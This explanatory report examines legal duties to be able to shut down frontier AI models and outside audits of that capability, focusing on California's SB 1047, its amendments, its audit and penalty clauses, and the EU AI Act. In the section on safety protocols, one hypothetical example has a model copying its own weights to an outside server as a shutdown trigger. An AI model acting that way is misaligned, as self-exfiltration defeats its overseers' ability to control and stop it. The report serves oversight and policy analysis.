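# Outside Audits of the Ability to Shut Down Frontier AI Models: Bills, Laws and What an Auditor Could Check

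## What shutting down a frontier model involves, and what an audit is

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and offer through chat products and programming interfaces. Since 2024, legislators in Congress and several US states have proposed rules for their developers. Some bills would require a developer to be able to shut its model down, which the press calls a "kill switch". Others would require the developer to let an independent outsider examine whether it meets its safety obligations. A few bills would require both, and some of the laws that passed require neither.

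Definitions of a frontier model vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Most of the laws go by how much computation the developer used for training, often more than 10^26 operations. The developer knows this amount before anyone tests the model.

### Where a model runs, and what stops it there

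A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces them by training the model, a computation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can then run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference. Because the file can be copied, one model can be in many places at once, and shutting it down takes different steps in each place.

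During training, a model runs on a cluster of machines, and an engineer can stop it by halting the job. But developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, as training proceeds, and these stay on disk after the halt. Someone can resume training from the latest checkpoint or run it as it is. The finished weights are also kept in storage, usually with backups. A stored file does nothing until someone loads it, so shutting down a stored model means blocking access to the file or deleting it. If the developer deletes every copy because of a false alarm, it can't restore the model.

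Most people use a frontier model through the developer's own servers, which hold the weights in memory and answer requests. To shut the model down there, staff can block all incoming requests and then end the inference processes on each machine. This is the easy case, because one company controls both the weights and the software that runs them.

Shutting down a model is harder when cloud companies resell it from their own data centres. If the developer's staff still run the serving software there, they can stop it themselves. If the cloud company's staff run it, the developer has to ask the company to stop it, and how quickly it responds depends on the contract. In *Deployment corrections*, an early framework for pulling back a released model, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised developers to take particular care with partners who have access to the weights, and to make sure beforehand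 that partners adopt the same emergency procedures.

Developers also use their own models. Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, and that research models and preview versions for partners run alongside the flagship. Closing the public service does not shut down any of these. A business can also pay for a fine-tuned model, which has had further training on the business's own data. If that model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off like any other. But Brundage and colleagues also mention custom weights that a developer has transferred to a data centre under a customer's control. To shut down a model there, the developer needs the customer's cooperation or a technical control that it built in before the handover.

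Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, nobody can recall them. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Stolen copies of closed models pose the same problem. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the first in the series, limited its "full shutdown" duty to models and copies in the developer's control.

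Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point is quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* as saying, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." She was talking about AI everywhere, on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. A closed frontier model is in far fewer places, and its developer ought to know most of them, though an outsider might want to check whether the developer does.

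A developer can also restrict a model without stopping it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, remove features, or forbid certain uses. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a political opposition uses AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) to destabilise a small country's government, and the agents depend on a generous request limit. The company lowers the limit for everyone except emergency services and similar customers on a pre-approved list. The model keeps running during this throttling, so a company that could only throttle would have no shutdown capability.

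Under shutdown itself O'Brien and colleagues put four measures of very different severity:

- taking the model off the market;
- cutting power to the machines that host it;
- decommissioning it, which includes destroying the data or the hardware;
- a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves.

Taking a model off the market ends customers' access, but the developer may still use it internally, and the weights remain. Cutting the power stops every process on the machines but leaves the weights in storage. Destroying the weights is permanent, but the developer can destroy only the copies it can find.

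### Capability, decision and order

People arguing about kill switches tend to confuse whether the developer can stop a model, whether it chooses to, and whether a government can force it to.

The ability to shut down a model is partly technical and partly organisational. Somebody has to know where the copies run, hold the credentials to halt them and be reachable at night. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write the response plan in advance, with named roles, thresholds for action and fallbacks for customers. They suggest placing it with a security operations centre, the team that handles an organisation's cyber incidents and is typically on duty around the clock.

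A developer that can shut down a model may still choose not to. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for much else to depend on it. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses have built on breaks their applications, may send them to competitors, and in certain industries could cause deaths, so the people with authority to decide have strong reasons to wait. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller firms are the most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Developers can make part of the decision ahead of time by setting automatic triggers, which suit failures that unfold faster than people can deliberate. O'Brien and colleagues would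 also keep a manual trigger for dangers that the automatic ones miss.

A shutdown order is a government's instruction to the developer to stop or restrict a model. It needs a legal basis, which can exist whether or not the developer has the capability to comply. If a statute lets an agency order a stop but requires no one to prepare for it, the order may reach a company that needs days to carry it out or cannot reach the copies at a partner's site. The decision stays with the company if a statute requires the capability but gives no official the power to demand its use. Much of the criticism of kill switches is about decisions and orders. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, for example, warned in ITPro of disruption and economic harm from a switch "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Most of that objection does not apply to a duty merely to have the capability.

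A customer's ability to stop one errant agent is separate from a developer's ability to stop its model for everyone. Kiteworks, a software company with an interest in the subject, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and ITPro reported that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

### Who vouches for a shutdown claim

Suppose a developer claims that it can stop every copy of its model that it controls within an hour. The easiest support to provide is a signed statement in which an executive certifies that the capability exists. The company may face penalties if the statement is false, but no one outside the company has checked the claim.

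The EU's AI Act has a stop requirement that relies largely on this kind of self-certification. Article 14, in the European Commission's published text, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to give the people who oversee a system a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that for seven of the eight areas of use the Act lists as high-risk, the supplier assesses its own compliance without any outside body and signs a declaration of conformity. The rules for those uses do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models cover testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting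 and cybersecurity, but not a stop function.

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims for evidence that the claims are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. An outside auditor therefore needs a criterion to judge the company against. This can come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. To check the one-hour claim, an auditor would want at least a list of the places where the model runs and the written shutdown procedure for each, and might then sample records or watch a rehearsal.

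A model evaluation tests the model itself, such as whether it can find software vulnerabilities or obeys an instruction to stop. An audit can use the results, but they are only slightly relevant to the one-hour claim, which concerns staff, servers and contracts. For example, a model that obeys every stop instruction in a laboratory may still be running on a partner's machines that nobody has listed.

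A government inspector may examine the same things as a private auditor, but has different powers. The inspector acts under a statute, can demand documents that the company would rather keep private, and can start a process that ends in a penalty. A private auditor works under a contract and is commonly paid by the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues see the danger in this and call for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They still prefer to build up private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise and agility.

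The auditor's signed opinion is a view, based on stated evidence, that the company met a stated criterion on a stated date. People tend to suppose it covers more, and Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. The criterion may be weak, and the model may be dangerous even if the company meets it, since a developer may have an excellent procedure for stopping a model it should never have released. A new partner site or a software change can also make the opinion misleading within days or weeks, which is why Brundage and colleagues want it to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding.

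Audits also differ in how much confidence the auditor offers. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. At the lowest, the only one they considered achievable when they wrote in January 2026, the auditor typically spends a few weeks to a few months on a single system, with access through its programming interface and a limited amount of internal information. The second takes months and adds internal safety documents, interviews across the company and records of how it allocates its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues judged the top two, which are meant to rule out deliberate deception, not yet feasible. They see the core difficulty at those levels as the "completeness problem", which is confirming that a company has left out nothing material. For a shutdown claim, the level of assurance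 matters most in checking the list of copies. An auditor at the lower levels can test whether the listed copies stop, but has to take much of the list on trust.

The method of checking matters as much as the level. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), which covers the EU rules, describes methods ranging from simple checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists, to experiments on whether human oversight works in a particular setting. One auditor could use a checklist and another an experiment to check compliance with the same sentence of a statute, and both could sign opinions that look alike.

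A required audit also covers shutdown only if its criterion, the standard the auditor checks against, includes it. If the statute has no shutdown duty and the company's safety framework has no shutdown commitment, an auditor can do a thorough job without checking whether anyone could turn the model off. If the framework does include a commitment, an audit of compliance with the framework will cover it, but the company could later rewrite the framework to remove the commitment. A statute can also impose a shutdown duty but accept the company's word that it has complied. The questions for each bill or law are therefore whether it requires the developer to be able to shut its model down, and whether it requires someone outside the company to check that it can.

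## The duty to be able to shut down in California's SB 1047

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and to have that ability before training began. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and both houses passed the final version at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no developer had to comply.

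### Who had to comply

The bill applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also created a new covered model. Whoever did the original training or the large fine-tune was the "developer" and took on the duties. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operation thresholds by regulation each year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which followed inflation.

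In mid-2024, no model on the market met these thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to meet them. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Wiener making a similar point to his critics, describing models "that, as far as we know, do not exist today". The shutdown duty was therefore a condition on building the next generation of models and did not affect those already in use.

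### What counted as a full shutdown

Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning (for example by connecting them to tools), copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A full shutdown had to include any of these that the developer controlled, whether or not the public could use them. A developer that closed its chat service but kept running the same model in its internal coding tools would not have carried out a full shutdown.

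Stopping a model does not require deleting it, so the developer could have kept the stored weights and restarted the model later. Shutdown offers little protection against an employee or intruder loading the weights again, a risk the bill addressed through a separate duty to protect the model against unauthorised access.

Section 22603(a)(2) required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before "beginning to initially train" a covered model. At that point the developer can show that it can halt a training job, but no customers or partner sites are using the model and no fine-tuned copies exist, and there may be none for months. The developer would have to build the ability to shut down the model in use, which matters most to the public, later as the model spread. The bill provided for this only indirectly, by requiring the developer to re-evaluate its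 procedures and capabilities every year.

The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would badly damage the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm summary, treats this risk as a factor in deciding whether to shut down at all. The wording also fits a developer that has already decided to shut down and is choosing how, since it mentions the risk from stopping "particular covered model derivatives". For instance, a company could stop its public service at once but wait a few hours before stopping a copy that a power utility depends on. The shutdown would not be full until that copy stopped, and the bill gave no guidance on how long such an exception could last.

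### Who would decide to use it

The bill let each developer decide when to shut down its models but made it commit to conditions in advance. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol, which later laws call a safety framework, describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It had to publish a redacted version and give the state's Attorney General the full text on request.

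The protocol would have had some force, because the developer would also have had to make sure that staff implemented it as written. For example, if a protocol required a full shutdown when the model copied its own weights to an outside server, a company that kept the model running after that happened would have broken the law as well as its own policy. But the developer could have chosen narrow conditions for a shutdown. It could also have changed the protocol later, as long as it published the new version within 30 days of a material change.

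Under SB 1047, no official could order a shutdown without going to court. An earlier draft, which the Assembly committee summarised in June, would have let the Attorney General seek a court order for a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat. The final version replaced this with a general power to ask a court for an injunction.

### What the bill left open

The bill did not define "promptly", so a developer that needed ten minutes to stop its own servers and three days to reach a partner's staff could have argued that both were prompt. It also did not define "controlled", and most of the hard cases depend on what that word means.

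The bill did not require a drill either. A developer could have met the duty with a written procedure and a list of people with the right credentials, without ever testing the procedure. The closest the bill came to requiring a test was in the annual statement of compliance, where the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to describe any testing that supported the statement. An officer who had relied only on documents could have described those instead. Outside auditors, whose annual audits were due to begin in 2026, would have had to use the same undefined word as their criterion.

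Supporters presented some of this openness as a merit. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, says the bill "does not prescribe specific ways" to perform full shutdowns and leaves developers free to choose. This is a fair argument for leaving the method open, since the steps depend on where a model runs, but a weaker one for leaving the time open. Legislators can set a number of hours and still let the company choose the method.

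The Government Operations Agency might have supplied the number. Under the bill text that the California Legislature printed on 22 August, the agency had to issue guidance by 2027 that could include more specific components of the developers' duties. Developers only had to "consider" this guidance. They were also exempt from the shutdown duty, and from the rest of the section, wherever it would strictly conflict with the terms of a contract with a federal government body.

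### The separate duty on computing clusters

Developers often train on hardware that belongs to someone else, and section 22604 put a parallel duty on operators of computing clusters. A cluster meant a set of machines that could train AI, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, the smallest such cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

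When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and network addresses and assess whether it intended to train such a model. Under section 22604(a)(6), the operator also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any resources used to train or run models under the customer's control. So the operator had to be able to cut off the machines without the customer's cooperation.

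This is a useful backstop because the company that owns the hardware can still stop the model if the developer's own staff fail to act or an intruder has locked them out. That company's duty was also broader than the developer's in one respect. Once a customer had passed the computing threshold, the duty covered models of any size that the customer ran on the hardware.

However, the drafting is loose. The bill defined "full shutdown" in terms of a developer and its models, which doesn't fit a phrase about shutting down "resources", so a court would have had to use the ordinary meaning. Until June, the operator's shutdown capability was for use "in the event of an emergency". The committee struck those words without replacing them, so the bill did not specify when an operator should shut down a customer's resources. Only developers were instructed to consider critical infrastructure.

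### How the definition changed between February and August

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times after Wiener introduced it, and the meaning of "full shutdown" narrowed substantially. The table shows the main stages.

| Text | What had to stop | Whose copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 16 April | The model, all copies and all derivatives, on computers and storage devices | Those held by "a person" |
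| 5 June | The same | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except copies under standard licences |
| 3 July | "Any of" training, the model and its derivatives | For derivatives only, those a developer controls |
| 22 August and final | "All of" training, the model and its derivatives | For the model and its derivatives, those a developer controls |

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and every copy on machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and a "person" could be any individual, company or association. Read literally, this definition meant that a developer had to be able to stop copies on anybody's computer. The 16 April version kept it word for word.

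In both versions, a developer was also exempt from the duty if it could show that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, objected that developers had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. Every developer of a covered model then needed the shutdown capability, which was not what the Chamber had wanted.

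By 5 June the definition no longer covered copies on everyone's computers, only those held by "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". It also excluded models obtained under a licence that anyone could accept without separate negotiation, which is how developers usually publish open-weight models. The committee then replaced the whole definition with a three-part list and limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer".

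The new list had two flaws, both still in the text that the California Legislature printed on 3 July. First, it defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three items, so a developer that could only halt training could have claimed to comply. Second, the entry for the model itself read "A covered model", without the limit to copies the developer controls. An unmodified copy on a stranger's computer was a derivative, which the duty did not cover if the developer did not control it, but it was arguably also "a covered model", which the duty did cover.

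The August amendments corrected both, changing "any of" to "all of" and "A covered model" to "A covered model controlled by a developer". The instruction about critical infrastructure and the $10 million floor for fine-tunes also date from August.

### The objections, and what the amendments did about them

The Assembly committee wrote that the shutdown requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill alongside the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. According to the committee's June analysis, the Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would be reluctant to publish weights at all, because they would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held liable for uses they could not control. The Chamber of Commerce also called the June exception for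 standard licences hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

The critics were right about the February wording, because a law that requires developers to recall published weights amounts to a ban on publishing them. The committee replied in its analysis that the bill covered only models that developers "themselves control", and that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Its amendments allowed developers to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without changing the model itself. Wiener's reply that the bill concerned only enormous future models was weaker. It reassured people who were publishing smaller models but did not address companies that planned to publish one above the threshold.

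Under the August wording, the objection about recalling copies no longer applied. According to the unsigned summary, once a developer has released the weights, other people's copies are outside its control and the shutdown requirement does not cover them. The Chamber's complaint about liability still applied in part. Before release, while it could still act, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives, including those it did not control, from causing critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave. The developer also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

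The committee's assurance about downloads also addresses a fear among people who build products on other companies' models, that the original developer could switch the model off. The amendments resolved this concern for downloaded copies but changed nothing for businesses that reach the model through the developer's servers. A full shutdown would have stopped their products too, and the bill did not require notice, a fallback or compensation. Those businesses were already exposed, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model whether or not a law requires it to be able to. Under the bill, the developer's own protocol might also have obliged it to do so.

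The instruction about critical infrastructure, added in August, only partly addressed the harm that a shutdown can do. It covered a limited class of systems, so a developer would usually not have had to consider a business whose customer service would collapse. It also applied only once the developer was shutting down a model, when staff have little time to find out who depends on it. The bill did not require developers to plan customers' fallbacks in advance, which O'Brien and colleagues advise, though a careful developer probably would have included fallbacks in its protocol.

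### The final wording applied to four cases

Under SB 1047, a company that trains a covered model, runs it on its own service and publishes the weights has to be able to stop its own copies, but not those that others have downloaded. Oddly, this means publishing shrinks the shutdown duty. Had the company kept the weights, it would have to be able to stop every copy it controls, wherever it runs. After publishing, it can comply by turning off its own servers, though most of the copies may be elsewhere. The bill's separate duty on operators of computing clusters covers a few of those copies. If someone runs a downloaded copy on rented machines and uses enough computing to train a covered model, the operator has to be able to cut them off. People running the model on a smaller scale, or on their own hardware, fall outside both duties.

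**A customer's fine-tune on the developer's servers.** The developer plainly has control of the copy, since its staff run the machines, but it is less clear that the copy is a derivative. The final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys 10^25, so only fine-tunes between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have qualified. Ordinary customers use far less. The Assembly committee cites OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also cites, with caution, leaked figures that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens.

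The $10 million floor in the definition of a derivative looks like a drafting mistake. The July text had no cost condition, so every smaller fine-tune was a derivative. In August legislators added the floor to the rule on when a fine-tuned model becomes a new covered model, where it protects small companies from becoming "developers". They added the same words to the definition of a derivative, where they exempt fine-tunes costing less than $10 million from the shutdown duty.

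A court could still have counted customers' fine-tunes as derivatives, because a hosted copy always runs together with other software, and the bill also treated a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative. The bill also told courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. But a developer's lawyer could have argued in good faith that most customers' fine-tunes were not among the copies the developer had to be able to stop. A customer that spent enough to pass both fine-tuning thresholds would have become a developer itself, and would have needed a way to shut down a model running on another company's servers.

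When a developer's own engineers run its model on machines rented from a cloud company, the developer controls the model and must be able to shut it down. The cloud company, as a cluster operator, must also be able to cut off the machines if the developer uses enough of them.

Suppose the cloud company holds the weights and sells access to the model as part of its own service, run by its own staff. The developer may have a contractual right to demand a stop, which one could call control. But the cloud company might have days to respond or a right to refuse, and the argument gets weaker the more discretion it has. The cloud company is not itself a "developer", because it did not train the model. Its duty as a cluster operator covers models under *the customer's* control, and it is running this one itself. On this reading, if the developer's contractual right falls short of control, neither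 company has to be able to stop the copy.

The June wording would have closed this gap because it explicitly covered copies held by cluster operators and machines "remotely provided by agreement". Legislators dropped both phrases when they rewrote the definition to satisfy open-weight developers. They could have exempted published copies and still covered those held under a private contract. Under the rewritten definition, a developer that had given its weights to a partner could have relied on the word "controlled", just as one that had published its weights could.

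The shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, so a developer could meet it while a stolen copy kept running. To prevent theft, the bill required developers to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training, appropriate to the risks and designed with well-resourced attackers in mind. If a theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the developer had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

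Stopping the stolen copy would then depend on finding it. If the thief had rented a large cluster, the bill would have required the operator to hold identifying details and be able to shut the machines down, but not to actually shut them down. A thief who only wanted to run the model, not train it further, might never have used enough computing power for the operator's duty to apply.

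## The outside audit in SB 1047, and the veto

Section 22603(e) of SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would also have required the developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2026. The auditor would check that the developer was meeting these duties, including the requirement to be able to shut the model down.

### How the audit would have worked

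The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid it, since the clause used the word "retaining". The auditor would have had to examine compliance with all of section 22603, following "best practices for auditors" and rules written by the Government Operations Agency. Auditors would have had access to unredacted material wherever their work needed it, so a developer could not have given them only the redacted protocol it published.

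The audit report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any noncompliance the auditor found, with recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to enforce it;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The bill then required the developer to publish the report and send the same version to the Attorney General. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It had to keep the full report, which the Attorney General could request, for as long as the model was available plus five years. The Attorney General's copy was exempt from public-records requests.

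The clause set no deadline for the auditor to finish or the developer to publish, although other duties in the same section had deadlines. The developer also did not have to act on the auditor's recommendations, as Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Newsom about the amended bill.

### From an officer's signature to an auditor's

As of 5 June 2024, the bill relied on developers to certify their own compliance. A senior officer had to do this every year under penalty of perjury, and senior staff had to arrange audits, using third parties "as appropriate". A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited auditors who sought accreditation, and those auditors would have judged developers against best practices that the Division adopted.

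The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments for its 18 June hearing that would have made outside audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model or using it commercially. The auditor would have judged the developer against the duties in the statute, which included shutdown, and no longer against the Division's best practices. The committee began its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If that is right, an officer's signature is weak evidence even under threat of perjury. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript CalMatters published.

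Legislators soon dropped the requirement to get a certificate before release. The legislative tracker Plural does not mention a certificate in its summary of the 3 July version, which had an annual audit from 2028. By the end of August, legislators had brought the first audits forward by two years and removed the Division and the reference to perjury from the bill. Anthropic had asked for both removals in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The center's Action Fund co-sponsored the bill.

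| Text | What the officer signed | What the outside auditor did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Optional |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | The same | From 2028, issued a certificate that the developer needed before release |
| 3 July | The same | From 2028, audited every year |
| Final | Annual statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury | From 2026, audited every year |

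The final version of the bill required an audit sooner than the committee's version did, but it gave the auditor less power. An auditor who found that the shutdown mechanism did not work could only record the finding, whereas under the committee's version the auditor could have withheld the certificate and kept the model off the market.

### What the auditor would have checked about shutdown

The audit would have had to cover "the requirements of this section", which included the developer's shutdown duty, the protocol's conditions for a shutdown, and the duty to implement the protocol as written.

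The protocol could have given the auditor something more definite to check than the undefined word "promptly". It had to describe in detail how the developer would fulfil its obligations under the chapter, and state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. If a developer had promised in its protocol that its on-call team could stop every hosted copy within an hour, an auditor could have checked whether the team could do so. But the developer chose the time limit, and a longer one would have made the audit easier to pass.

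The clause was vague about how thorough the audit had to be. The auditor could assess the developer's "steps to comply" by reviewing documents, and did not have to watch a shutdown or state that the mechanism worked. The auditor had a right of access to "materials", which clearly covers procedures and logs but less clearly covers attending a rehearsal. The clause also gave the auditor no rights against a cloud company that ran the model for the developer.

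The Government Operations Agency could have settled much of this. The bill required it to issue binding rules for these audits by 1 January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and those rules could have made auditors attend a drill. The agency's guidance to developers about their own duties was not binding. Anthropic worried about this arrangement because rules for auditors can become rules for the companies they audit. For shutdown, that might have been an advantage, because developers would have had to hold a drill for auditors to attend.

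The first audits would have started a year before those rules were due. During 2026 an auditor would have had only the "best practices for auditors" to go by, so two firms could have checked shutdown in very different ways. Readers of the published reports might not have noticed, because a developer has good security reasons to black out the list of sites, the staff with credentials and the order of steps, which would show how thorough the auditor had been.

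The timing of the audit also did not depend on when a model was trained or released. A developer needed the shutdown capability before training began, but if it started training in February 2026 and released the model in September, it might have received its first audit report in December.

The audit did not cover section 22604, which required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's machines. An operator had to keep records of its policies for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request, but nobody was required to review them. If a developer's protocol relied on its cloud company to cut off the machines when its own staff failed to, an auditor would have wanted evidence that the cloud company could do this, but the company had no duty to provide any.

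### Mistakes in the cross-references

Two references in the audit provisions point to the wrong place. One is in section 22603(e)(2), which required auditors to follow the regulations that the agency issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code. Subdivision (d) is about how much computing power makes a model a covered model, while the audit rules are in subdivision (e). This error would probably have had little effect, because subdivision (e) itself describes the audit rules as binding and the penalty clause covers auditors who break any regulation under section 11547.6.

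The other error is in the penalty clause, section 22606(a)(3), which singles out auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit clause. Paragraph (6) is the developer's duty to publish the report, while the ban on auditors knowingly making a material misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). This error too has little effect, because the clause also penalises auditors who intentionally or recklessly violate any other paragraph, and someone who knowingly misrepresents a fact does so intentionally. Both errors look like leftovers from an earlier numbering.

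The same clause gives no figure for an auditor's first violation, a gap that could have mattered more. It sets a maximum fine of $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", which covers cluster operators, then $100,000 for any later violation and $10 million in total for related ones. A lawyer defending an auditor who had lied once could have argued that no fine applied, though a judge following the instruction to read the bill liberally might have applied the $50,000 anyway.

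### What could follow from a bad report

The bill would have let the Attorney General seek a fine from a developer of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A newly trained model was covered only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

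These fines applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Suppose an auditor reports that a developer has no way to stop the fine-tuned copies it runs at a partner's data centre, but nothing has gone wrong. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to fix the problem, and could recover legal costs. The Attorney General could not obtain the percentage fine unless a court accepted that the missing capability was itself an imminent risk, which would be hard to argue if the model was behaving normally.

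If the developer ignored the report and the model later did damage for six hours because nobody could stop it, the developer could be fined, and the report would be evidence against it. So the audit would have worked mostly as a warning that made doing nothing riskier. Publishing the report might have added some pressure, if the finding was not redacted.

A developer that never hired an auditor would likewise have been open to a court order, but not to a percentage fine until something went wrong. Auditors and cluster operators could have been fined before then. A cloud company without a working cut-off could have been liable for up to $50,000 even if no one was harmed, while the developer whose model it hosted was not liable for any fixed sum.

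The limit on developers' fines matches another of Anthropic's July requests, which was to have no penalties without harm or an imminent risk. In August the company still objected that the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred, calling this "a vector for overreach". That objection has some force for the vaguer duties, because a judge would have to decide what "reasonable care" meant before anything had happened. It has much less force for shutdown, because a shutdown capability exists for emergencies, and a penalty imposed only after harm would come after the capability had failed.

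### Whether anyone could do the audits

The most common substantive objection was that the standards did not exist. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, wrote to the Speaker of the State Assembly on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". In an earlier letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren complained that developers would have to follow guidance that "does not yet exist". The final text partly answers that complaint, because it only required developers to consider such guidance. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the public reporting that the August amendments had added but still opposed the bill.

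Their argument is strongest for the duties that depend on predicting what a model might do. There was no agreed test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so an auditor could hardly certify that a developer had tested for it properly. Checking whether staff can halt a set of servers takes much less new science. The difficulty is finding every copy of the model, and better benchmarks don't help with that.

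Opponents raised the shortage of qualified auditors most fully in later debates. In 2025 the Legislature considered AB 1405, a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would impose mandatory audits before standards or qualified auditors existed. The coalition expected costly and inconsistent audits that could damage trust in auditing. The complaint about mandatory audits fits SB 1047 better, because AB 1405 applied to audits that other statutes required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

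The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association that had opposed SB 1047 unless amended, made the same case in 2025, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "immature". In August 2026 it still described auditing as a developing field, this time to oppose SB 813, a bill to officially recognise outside assessors. So in the association's own view, two years without a general audit requirement had not produced a mature profession. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 1047 could lead to clear standards and a working audit industry if the state implemented it well, but that poor implementation might leave auditors spending their time on things other than safety.

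The August amendments moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, which left the industry about sixteen months to prepare and made any shortage of auditors more pressing. But the final bill did not require auditors to be accredited, so any firm following best practices could have done the work. Legislators had also dropped the certificate by early July, so a shortage of auditors would have delayed reports without blocking releases. Developers could probably have found someone to sign, but the signature might not have meant much. In January 2026, the month the duty would have begun, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the lowest of their four levels of assurance was achievable.

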